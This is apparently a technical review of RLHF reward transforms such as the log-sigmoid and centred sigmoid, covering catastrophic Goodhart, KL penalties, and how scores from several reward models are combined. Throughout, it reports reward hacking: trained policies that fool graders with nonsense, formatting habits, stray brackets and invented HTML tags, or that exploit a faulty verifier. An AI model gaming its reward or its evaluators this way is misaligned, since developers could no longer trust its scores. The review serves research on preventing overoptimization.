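The user sees almost no change, because in the last row 9,999 responses in 10,000 still come from the base policy. The remaining one has a huge reward because of a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise above the base policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. A KL penalty can therefore permit any amount of reward with no gain in quality, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

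Training may not find such a policy, because many policies earn a high reward and reinforcement learning could reach one where both reward and KL divergence are large. An algorithm that learns from sampled responses also has to sample the extreme ones before it can reinforce them.

### Why an upper limit removes the failure

The construction needs a reward that grows faster than its probability shrinks, which is impossible if u has an upper limit. For A, B and C, the base policy's average log-sigmoid score is −1.35, and the maximum possible score is 0. Replacing 1% of the policy's output with other responses therefore raises the average by at most 0.0135, however high their raw scores are. The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.005 nats, where the heavy-tailed reward gained 150,000, the sigmoid can gain at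 most 0.05.

A concave transformation with no upper limit may not be enough. If F(t) = 1/t³, the square root of the reward exceeds s with probability 1/s⁶, still a heavy tail. The tail of log(1 + r) is lighter, falling like e^(−3s), but the optimum still exists only for β above 1/3, because the average of e^(u/β) is infinite otherwise. The curve that Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose is logarithmic above its threshold, so it would also require a large enough β.

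The limit also has to apply to each response individually. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a sigmoid to the policy's average reward. A few responses with enormous reward errors can raise that average enough to bring the sigmoid close to its maximum. The best way to improve the objective further is then to reduce the KL divergence towards zero, so nearly optimal policies are no better than the base policy.

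An alternative is to change the penalty instead of the scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which counts large probability ratios more heavily, to a degree set by its order α. It becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. Under a cap on the divergence of order 2, the optimal policy weights each response by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no probability to responses below it. Above the threshold, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially.

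They prove that such a cap limits the reward that training can gain, and that best-of-k also avoids a severe version of the failure. Their guarantee covers tails that fall like e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but not the 1/t³ in the table. For the log-sigmoid's optimal policy, the curve itself limits every probability ratio to 1/W, with no assumption about tails. That limit still loosens as β falls.

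Bounding the reward can also be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true objective is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so confining them to a fixed interval would remove the agent's incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so it would preserve the incentive to avoid huge losses but not to seek huge gains.

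### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous because of an outlier in one plot. On 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy, Starling's scores also looked normal.

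Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution. An additional search for token sequences that Starling would overrate found one that scored 2.24, the highest of the search, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. This sequence was so improbable under the base policy that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats. Doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas catastrophic Goodhart involves a large gain in reward for a small divergence.

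The evidence covers only two fairly small models and one search method, and there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences. But Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially for their experiments. On present evidence, the one failure that an upper limit rules out completely is probably not what goes wrong in most RLHF runs.

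Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed overoptimization, with quality falling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the responses the reward model overrates most tend to be worse than their scores alone would suggest.

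### Where the curve has to flatten

A distribution that Kwa and colleagues use in a footnote illustrates the problem. True quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for mediocre ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet among responses that score 4 or more, mediocre ones outnumber those with a true quality of 4 or more by over 500 to 1.

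If a developer trains with a hard ceiling and a very small β, the trained policy is the base policy restricted to responses that score at or above the ceiling. Its average quality depends on where the ceiling is.

| Ceiling on the score | Base-policy responses that reach it | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

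Flattening helps only if the curve bends near the point where scores stop tracking quality, which is close to 1 in this example. A ceiling at 0 stops training while higher scores still mean better responses, and a ceiling at 3 lets training continue long after they no longer do. That point cannot be found from the scores alone. The 85th percentile, the default reference for helpfulness, would be above that point, at about 1.9.

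Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to locate such points, which they call proxy points, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two scores. METEOR measures how closely a reply matches the wording of a human's reply, and an intent score measures whether it serves the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of lexical quality and diversity in place of human judgement. When they trained on either score alone, without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell, and the proxy point was the value of the score at which the average peaked.

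Because the two scores are correlated, raising one also moves the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation results as a function of both scores and took its highest point. That point differed from the pair of separate turning points and worked better as a target.

Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the base policy while holding each average score at a target, its proxy point. The weight on a score rises when the score is below its target and can turn negative when it is above. Setting the targets 10% too low made early progress faster but left the final evaluation score lower. Setting them 10% too high also gave worse results, because training pushed the scores past the range where they were useful.

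These targets apply to average scores over many responses, while a transform flattens the score of each response. In principle, a policy could meet such a target with a few extreme responses, as in catastrophic Goodhart. That wasn't a danger here because METEOR can't exceed 1.

Finding the points took ten training runs, all checked against the evaluation measure. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this to a single longer run by adjusting the targets during training with a search that tries nearby values and moves towards the better ones. They caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. The search also still needed the evaluation measure throughout. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model, repeats the search several times and keeps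 the most cautious result. It too needs a gold model to show where quality starts to fall.

Finding the turning point requires something other than the reward model, whose score keeps rising on both sides of it. Fu and colleagues likewise used a separate judge to estimate that scores lose meaning above an implied preference of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues' reference percentile needs no outside judge, but a developer still has to check separately whether the reward model is right at that level.

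## Experiments with a single reward model

Two papers tested these curves in full training runs with one reward model, and their results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid beat raw scores at every KL divergence they tried. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on the log-sigmoid performed about as well as the model it started from, while one trained on the centred sigmoid did much better.

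### The log-sigmoid at equal KL divergence

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments for a 2024 paper on models that are tiny by current standards. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a version of Google's PaLM 2, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both based on the 220-million-parameter T5-base. They trained each reward model on half of a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons and used the other half in training the policy. They trained every policy for 20,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

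Detecting overoptimization required judges that the policy hadn't trained against. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset. A response won under this judge if it scored above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other judge, a medium-sized PaLM 2, compared a response from the trained policy with one from the base policy. The winner was the response it preferred in the majority of samples, with eight samples taken for each order of the responses.

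Training with six to eight values of β for each transform and task produced policies at a range of KL divergences. On both tasks and according to both judges, the log-sigmoid policies had higher win rates than the raw-score policies at the same KL divergence.

T5-XXL's helpfulness test somewhat favours the log-sigmoid because it counts how many responses pass the 85th percentile, which is also where Wang and colleagues set the transform's reference value. A policy trained on raw scores gets no extra credit for passing that threshold by a wide margin. However, the log-sigmoid's advantage also appeared with other percentiles and in PaLM 2's comparisons with random base-policy responses, so it doesn't depend on this choice. A more serious limitation is that T5-XXL may have learned some of the same errors as T5-base from their shared data. No people judged the responses.

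Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid policies also had the narrower spread of scores described earlier, at several KL divergences. Having fewer very high scores is an improvement only if those scores were wrong, so they grouped responses by T5-base score and looked at how T5-XXL scored each group. The log-sigmoid reduced overoptimization most clearly among the responses with the highest T5-base scores, where its curve is flattest.

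They also counted two habits that reward models tend to overrate. For helpfulness, they counted answers formatted as lists, a habit Eisenstein and colleagues had already observed. For harmlessness, they examined a raw-score policy about 14 nats from the base policy and found that the dominant theme of its responses was that the user should talk to a professional. They then counted responses containing words like "therapist", "lawyer" or "police". Both habits became more common with raw scores and were much rarer with the log-sigmoid. The harmlessness count may exaggerate the difference, because they chose the words by reading a raw-score policy's output. If a log-sigmoid policy had developed some other bad habit, it would not have shown up in this count.

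### One epoch on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B for both the policy and the reward model. They trained with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset and saved ten checkpoints of the policy. They tested the policies on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 choosing between each policy's response and the base policy's. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

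| Training on | Win rate after one epoch | Average length after one epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (base policy) | 50.0% | 899 | 50.0% |
| raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 70.5% |
| score in standard deviations from the running mean | under 0.1% | 3,183 | 69.9% |
| score clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 70.6% |
| log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 72.2% |
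| min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 69.0% |
| centred sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 69.4% |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range so far, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. At any given moment, the scaled score is a linear function of the original score.

By the end of the epoch, the raw-score policy gave useless responses. A request for slides on chip design in aerospace produced a passage about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". The failure was less bizarre with Anthropic's helpfulness data, where a request to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas produced praise for Caribbean beaches and resorts. PAR kept a high win rate throughout the epoch on that dataset too.

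By contrast, the last column shows that all the methods in the table reached win rates between 69% and 72% at their best checkpoints, as did three methods that change the reward model itself. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't raise peak performance. It instead keeps the win rate near the peak for longer, so developers have more time to stop training before quality falls. That matters most to developers who can't afford to run a separate judge throughout training, because they can't tell from the reward model's own score that the peak has passed.

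The log-sigmoid's 1.7-point lead at the best checkpoint is too small to mean much, since a win rate near 70% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by win rate on a separate test set, and PAR's best checkpoint by that measure did worse on AlpacaEval than its final one. The abstract's claim that PAR beats every competitor by at least 5 points doesn't match these results either, since min-max scaling was only 3.8 points behind.

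### Why the papers disagree about the log-sigmoid

The biggest difference is probably the strength of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues chose β separately for each transform to compare policies at equal KL divergence. Fu and colleagues list a single value, 0.005, which is about 18 times smaller than the lowest value Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness with raw scores and four times smaller than their lowest with the log-sigmoid. The reward models may have used somewhat different units, but the gap is large. At 0.005, the previous section's bound on KL divergence for the log-sigmoid is about 140 nats, too loose to constrain the policy in practice. With so weak a penalty, a transform can only delay overoptimization.

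Fu and colleagues also tuned their settings so that the reward model's score would keep growing. This makes the experiment a good stress test, but it doesn't show how each method performs at its best settings. For example, a developer who saw the log-sigmoid policy deteriorating could have raised β.

The papers also compare methods at different points in training. A comparison at equal KL divergence measures how much quality a method gains for a given amount of change in the policy. A comparison after one epoch also depends on how fast the policy changes, so a method can do better because it changes the policy more slowly. Both results can therefore be right. The log-sigmoid may gain a lot of quality for a given KL divergence and still let the policy change too much when β is very small. Its high win rate at the best checkpoint is consistent with this.

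The results also depend on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of ten, the final log-sigmoid policy scored 4.82, higher than the base policy it started from (4.56) and close to min-max scaling (4.88). The raw-score policy scored 1.93.

PAR did better than the log-sigmoid with the same β. To help explain why, the table compares the slopes of the two curves. The slope is how much the transformed reward rises with one more point of score.

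| Centred score z | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Slope of sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With the same reference value, the log-sigmoid and PAR curves are almost equally flat at high scores, but below the reference the log-sigmoid is up to 50 times steeper. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so if longer answers raise the scores on low-scoring prompts, it may lengthen its answers to all prompts. This could explain why the log-sigmoid policy's responses were longer than PAR's.

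Fu and colleagues also used different reference values for the two transformations, the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores for the log-sigmoid and the scores of ordinary base-policy responses for PAR. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then at 4 points above the mean the log-sigmoid's slope is about 0.05 and PAR's is about 0.03. They didn't report running the log-sigmoid with a lower reference, so the effect of the curve can't be separated from the effect of the reference.

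### Where reward hacking begins

In the runs by Fu and colleagues, the win rate began to fall when the average reward-model score reached about 6 with raw scores, standardised scores, clipped scores and the log-sigmoid. With min-max scaling and PAR, the score stayed below that level throughout the first epoch. This suggests that a method's success depended on keeping the policy's score below the level at which the reward model became unreliable.

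Other experiments changed that level directly. Training on min(r, 5), a hard ceiling on the raw score, reduced reward hacking over two epochs, and lowering the ceiling reduced it further. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the reward-model score and raising the win rate. This is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty brings no gain in true quality at a given KL divergence, because Fu and colleagues compared policies after equal amounts of training, when a policy with a larger β has moved less from its starting point.

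The calibration results described earlier suggest a similar limit, at an implied win probability of about 0.8. Win rate dropped beyond that point, but PAR largely avoided the drop because its policy stayed at lower implied probabilities. Methods that alter the reward model, such as averaging the weights of several reward models, had poorly calibrated probabilities throughout.

A bounded curve that flattens too late gives little protection against reward hacking. One of the S-shaped curves that Fu and colleagues tested, σ(3(z − 3)), also runs from 0 to 1 but is steepest 3 points above the reference. More than 99% of its rise lies above a centred score of about 1.4, which corresponds to an implied probability of 0.8. The policy learned slowly at first and later showed reward hacking. Bounding the reward was evidently not enough, because nearly all the incentive lay in the range where scores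 were unreliable.

Fu and colleagues then trained for a second epoch with the three methods that had done best on the benchmarks: PAR, min-max scaling and weight averaging. Only PAR kept its high win rate. The researchers still expect any of these methods to fail if training goes on long enough.

### Does a bounded reward work by steadying the value network?

Fu and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on how PPO learns. The reward model scores only complete responses, but training has to adjust the probability of each token (a small piece of text) in the response. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the total reward from the text so far. PPO makes the chosen tokens more likely if the actual total is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower.

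The value network learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the actual total rewards. When rewards are large and vary widely, these errors are large too, and poor predictions lead to erratic changes in the policy. In Fu and colleagues' training curves, the value network's loss was much steadier with PAR than with raw scores. They say PAR helps partly because small rewards are easier to predict.

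Their theorem on bounded returns, described earlier, is meant to support this. It relies on the fact that the variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the square of the interval's width. The theorem's bound is infinite at γ = 1, the discount factor they used.

A simpler argument gives a more useful bound. PAR assigns a single reward between 0 and 1, at the last token, so the variance of the total reward is at most 0.25 even with γ = 1, ignoring the small KL penalties. With raw scores from −10 to 10, the variance could reach 100. The log-sigmoid has no such bound, because a response 20 points below the reference gets a reward of −20. If unpredictable rewards are the problem, the log-sigmoid should do worse than the sigmoid, and it did.

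The success of min-max scaling in the first epoch also fits this explanation, because it strengthens the KL penalty but has no flat part that could make high scores less attractive relative to middling ones. Dividing the scores by their range has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by that range. If the scores span 20 points, a β of 0.005 acts like 0.1, the value that reduced reward hacking when Fu and colleagues applied it to raw scores. The standard deviation is usually several times smaller than the range, so dividing by it strengthens the penalty much less, and the policy trained with that scaling collapsed.

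A developer could separate these effects by using min-max scaling and dividing β by the same range. This leaves the optimal policy the same as with raw scores but makes the rewards much easier to predict. If reward hacking still disappeared, the value network would be the likely cause. Fu and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

Their other results suggest that variance is only part of the explanation. The late-bending sigmoid led to reward hacking even though its rewards stayed within the same range as PAR's. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean roughly halves the variance if scores are normally distributed, yet the policy trained this way collapsed completely. The upper clipping limit rose with the average score, so the policy always had an incentive to raise its scores. Min-max scaling kept rewards between 0 and 1 in the second epoch too, but its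 win rate still fell.

Results from image and video generation also favour the incentive explanation. In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) train generators to show a chosen attribute, such as an oil-painting style, without losing general quality. Their bounded reward has much the same shape as the log-sigmoid. It rises below a target level, which they set using real examples of the attribute, and flattens near and above it. In one set of experiments, they trained with VADER, which adjusts the generator directly using the reward's gradient and needs no value network. The bounded reward still balanced the attribute and visual quality better than the unbounded one.

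### Training without a value network

GRPO has no value network and normalises rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. Fu and colleagues ran it on Gemma2-2B with groups of five and saw no reward hacking, even with raw scores. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the reward model's score fell with it. PAR was only slightly better than raw scores. Min-max scaling made no difference, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any linear change to the scores.

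They attribute the absence of reward hacking to the absence of a value network, but more recent experiments show that reward hacking can occur without one. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with Dr. GRPO, which also has no value network. This GRPO variant subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On grade-school maths problems, a small language model graded each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, and policies fooled it with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. Without a KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with the paper's proposed penalty on large gradients it rose to 67.8%.

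Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) observed the same problem with Dr. GRPO and ordinary preference-trained reward models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model in place of people.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the reward came from a faulty checker that accepts or rejects answers. At the start, 56.2% of the answers it accepted were wrong. After a short run of GRPO, the share of answers the checker accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened with all five random seeds.

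The maths grader and the faulty checker both gave bounded rewards, so a bounded reward without a value network can still be hacked. Flattening helps when a good response can reach the flat part of the curve without exploiting errors, because the policy then gains little from exploiting them. It can't help when the reward model gives top scores to nonsense and low scores to honest attempts. If the checker's reward has only two values, a transform can't change their relative spacing.

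It is less clear why Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO. Their policy may not have reached the scores at which the reward model becomes unreliable, since the score was already falling by the end of the run.

GRPO also changes the effect of a transform. The table shows the normalised rewards for three groups of three responses, with a reference value of 2. The first group contains A, B and C from the earlier example. The second contains three excellent responses, and the third contains B, C and the nonsense response D, which the reward model scores at 30.

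| Scores in the group | Normalised rewards, raw scores | Normalised rewards, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.36, 0.34, 1.02 |
| 6, 7, 8 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.36, 0.36, 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 30 | −0.78, −0.63, 1.41 | −1.39, 0.49, 0.91 |

In the second group, the log-sigmoid's values differ by less than 0.02, but dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the differences. Training then pushes about as hard to separate three excellent responses as to separate a poor one from two better ones, which removes most of the protection from the flat part of the curve.

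In the third group, the log-sigmoid has a benefit that remains after the division. With raw scores, D raises the average so much that C, a good response, falls below it, and training makes C less likely. The log-sigmoid keeps C above average, so training makes it more likely. D becomes more likely in both cases.

Weng and colleagues point out that this normalisation can remove the scale built into a bounded reward. Their version of GRPO instead divides by a fixed number for each training stage, so updates shrink as outputs approach the target.

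Leaving out the division can cause the opposite problem. *SHIFT* (2026) describes training a video generator on the output of a network that tells real videos from generated ones. When the reward was the sigmoid of that output, most values were close to 0 or 1, so the differences within each group nearly vanished and training stalled. Using the raw output and limiting the size of each update worked better. No reference value was subtracted before the sigmoid was applied, so many of its inputs may have started on a flat part of the curve.

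*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) combined GRPO with a log-sigmoid reward, though for a different purpose. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write answers that a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would mistake for its own. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the stronger model identified the answer as its own. This is a log-sigmoid because the probability is the sigmoid of a difference between two of the stronger model's outputs. It worked better than the other functions of the probability that the paper tested. The trained model's accuracy also rose by 5 to 13 percentage points in four areas, including maths and programming.

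The strong model's yes/no answer gives log-odds directly, so this reward needs no reference response. The researchers kept the probability above one in a million, so the reward could not fall below about −13.8. The experiment suggests that a log-sigmoid can be a good training signal under GRPO, but it doesn't test whether the log-sigmoid prevents overoptimization of a reward model trained on human preferences.

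### Larger models

The largest policy in either set of experiments on human-preference rewards was Gemma2-2B. No 2026 language-model study appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' or Fu and colleagues' results with a larger policy, or used either transform as a baseline for a new method. Ackermann and colleagues compare their method with KL penalties, and Ono and colleagues compare theirs mainly with ensembles and other methods that account for errors in the reward model. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a learned adjustment to the reward, but compares this method only with standard training algorithms. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites both transforms as ways to control overoptimization but reports no new tests of them. There is no clear public record of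 a laboratory using either transform to train a released model.

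## Summing log-sigmoid scores as a logical AND

Developers usually want a response to have several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often train a separate reward model for each. If training adds up the raw scores, a very high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues add up log-sigmoid scores instead, and argue that the sum acts as a logical AND, rewarding responses that are good on every quality.

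### From one attribute to several

The derivation extends the one for a single attribute. The trained model should now answer as the base policy would if it gave only responses that are good on all n attributes, so the reward has to be

u(x, y) = log P(good on every attribute | x, y).

Each reward model gives σ(z_i), the probability that the response is good on that model's attribute, where z_i is the score minus the attribute's reference value. These probabilities don't determine the probability that the response is good on every attribute. If half of people find a response helpful and half find it harmless, the share who find it both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

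Wang and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption. For a given prompt and response, the judgement on each attribute is independent of the judgements on the others. Helpful responses may still be harmful more often than unhelpful ones, because the assumption concerns only the disagreement that remains once the response is fixed. The joint probability is then a product, σ(z_1) · σ(z_2) · … · σ(z_n), and its logarithm is a sum:

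u(x, y) = log σ(z_1) + log σ(z_2) + … + log σ(z_n).

This result, their Theorem 2, requires the Bradley-Terry model to hold and training to reach the optimum, as in the one-attribute case. *FUDGE* (2021), a method for steering a language model while it writes, had already combined attributes by summing log-probabilities from separate predictors, under the same assumption. Wang and colleagues use the sum as a training reward and get the probabilities from comparisons.

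Their example has two attributes, A and B. One response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both. Another does so with probability 0.45 on A and 0.99 on B. Summing raw scores amounts to multiplying odds, and the two products are equal:

- balanced response: 9 × 9 = 81
- uneven response: 9/11 × 99 = 81

Training on the raw sum therefore leaves the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the base policy. Summing log-sigmoid scores amounts to multiplying probabilities instead of odds, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.4455 for the uneven one. Training then multiplies the ratio by about 1.8 in favour of the balanced response at β = 1, and by about 395 at β = 0.1.

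Multiplying odds lets a high enough score on B offset any failure on A, because odds have no upper limit. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so their product can't exceed the smallest of them. A response with a 45% chance of being good on A has at most a 45% chance of being good on both, however well it does on B.

### How much one attribute can still pay for another

That limit only matters when a response is already fairly good on the attribute whose gain must offset the loss. Suppose a response has the same centred score on both attributes, and rewriting it lowers one score by 2 points. The table shows how many points the other score must rise to leave the total unchanged.

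| Starting score on both attributes | Gain needed, raw sum | Gain needed, log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 2.01 |
| −4 | 2 | 2.11 |
| −2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 2 | no gain is enough |
| 2 | 2 | no gain is enough |

When both scores are well below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so a gain in one attribute offsets a nearly equal loss in the other, as in a raw sum. At β = 1, training favours a response with centred scores of (−4, −4) over one with (−6, −2) by only about 1.1 to 1.

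A smaller β magnifies this preference. In their two-attribute training runs with the transformed sum, Wang and colleagues used values from about 0.014, where the 1.1 to 1 ratio becomes 700 to 1, to 0.11, where it becomes 2.4 to 1. But a smaller β magnifies every other difference as well, so at any β, being balanced helps the (−4, −4) response as much as an extra tenth of a point on one attribute would.

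For two attributes there is an exact formula. Compare a response that scores m on both with one that scores m + d and m − d, so that their raw sums are equal. At β = 1, the log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced response by a factor of

(cosh m + cosh d) / (cosh m + 1),

where cosh t = (e^t + e^(−t))/2. Since cosh m is the same for m and −m, (4, 4) beats (6, 2) by exactly the same 1.1 to 1 as (−4, −4) beats (−6, −2). The factor becomes large only when d is greater than the distance from m to the reference, which puts the uneven response's two scores on opposite sides of the reference. For instance, (0, 0) beats (4, −4) by 14 to 1. The preference for balance is thus mostly a preference for responses that pass on both attributes over responses that pass on one and clearly fail on the other.

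The log-sigmoid sum scores (−4, −4) and (−6, −2) almost equally, as the stated goal requires. Each response has about a 0.03% chance of being good on both attributes, so a policy that imitates good responses has almost no reason to favor either. The sum also rewards progress on either attribute, whereas a strict pass-or-fail AND would give both responses zero and offer no reward for improving them. However, the sum is a poor fit for a developer who regards a harmlessness score of −6 as a disaster and −4 as a nuisance, because two extra points of helpfulness almost offset the difference.

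### When judgements are correlated

Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car without the key, and the base policy gives equal probability to three responses.

- X divides people by temperament. Half are lenient and call it both helpful and harmless, and half are strict and call it neither.
- Y gets 60% approval on each attribute, and the two judgements are independent.
- Z contains instructions that people disagree about. 30% think they would work and call the response helpful but harmful. Another 30% think they wouldn't work and call it harmless but unhelpful. The remaining 40% call it both helpful and harmless.

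| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Both, actual | Both, by the product | Trained on actual | Trained on product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 39.7% | 22.7% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 36% | 36% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Z | 70% | 70% | 40% | 49% | 31.7% | 44.5% |

(The last two columns use β = 1.) X is the response that most people find good on both attributes, but the product ranks it last. The error comes entirely from the assumption about how the judgements combine, since each reward model scores its own attribute correctly.

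The size of the possible error depends on the probabilities. If a response is good on one attribute with probability p and on the other with probability q, the probability that it is good on both is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. For two probabilities of 0.9, the range is 0.8 to 0.9, and for 0.45 and 0.99, it is 0.44 to 0.45. The balanced response in the example by Wang and colleagues is therefore about 1.8 to 2.0 times as likely to be good on both attributes, whatever the correlation between them.

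For poor responses, the joint probability depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A response with centred scores of (−4, −4) has a 1.8% chance of being good on each attribute, so its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 0 to 1.8%. The product puts it at 0.03%. If the few people who approve of a response on its worse attribute also approve of it on the other, the joint probability equals the smaller of the two individual probabilities. The joint probability for (−4, −4) would then be 7.3 times that for (−6, −2), instead of 1.1 times. The one-for-one trade between scores among bad responses therefore follows from assuming independence, not from the meaning of AND.

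Whether the independence assumption is reasonable depends on who judges the response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the preference data in these experiments, collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the data don't show how one person's two judgements are related. They do fit a different version of the goal, in which one randomly chosen person judges helpfulness and another, chosen separately, judges harmlessness. Independence then holds by construction, even for X and Z. But a developer may care more about whether a single user would find the response both helpful and harmless, which depends on the correlation between that user's two judgements.

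Some evidence suggests that one judge's scores for different attributes are correlated. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies. After a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and judge severity, a judge's scores on different competencies still had an average correlation of 0.26. Educational researchers call this a halo effect. Trained human raters also showed it on two sets of English essays. When six of the cheaper models graded each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli stresses that the exact figures depend heavily on the statistical model, and essay grades aren't preferences between chatbot replies. But a developer who gets every attribute score from a single call to one judge should probably not treat the scores as independent.

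The same independence assumption appears in neurosymbolic learning, where neural networks are trained to satisfy logical rules. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove that assuming independence given the input biases such networks towards overconfidence and leaves them unable to represent uncertainty among several valid answers. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead models the dependence between criteria in rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. It draws a graph of how the criteria for a prompt depend on each other and adjusts each criterion's score accordingly before combining the scores. This requires information about the dependence, which separately trained reward models don't provide.

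### Reference values in place of weights

A developer who sums raw scores normally gives each attribute a weight. Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights because they see no clear interpretation for the weights. They use the reference values to set priorities instead, since an attribute's transformed score flattens sooner when its reference value is lower.

Unlike a weight, a reference value has an effect that varies from response to response. The slope of the log-sigmoid, 1 − σ(z), is the rate at which the sum rises with an attribute's score. Suppose harmlessness has a reference of 0 and helpfulness a reference of 2. If a response has raw scores of 1 on both, a small increase in helpfulness adds 2.7 times as much to the sum as the same increase in harmlessness. At raw scores of 6 the ratio is 7.3, close to its upper limit of e², though an increase in either attribute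 adds little. At raw scores of −5 the two count almost equally.

Reference values therefore can't set priorities among attributes when comparing responses that are bad on all of them. Each attribute then counts in its reward model's own units, so the model with larger score gaps has more influence, as in an unweighted sum of raw scores. Larger gaps can result merely from less noisy labels, so this influence may be unrelated to what the developer cares about.

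Weights on the transformed scores would work in that range, and they have an interpretation if β is read as setting the number of judges. Doubling the harmlessness term squares its probability, which gives the chance that two independent judges both call the response harmless. A developer can also introduce weights by accident, for example by adding separate reward models for politeness and respectfulness. If both respond to the same features of the text, the product counts that quality twice.

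### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness

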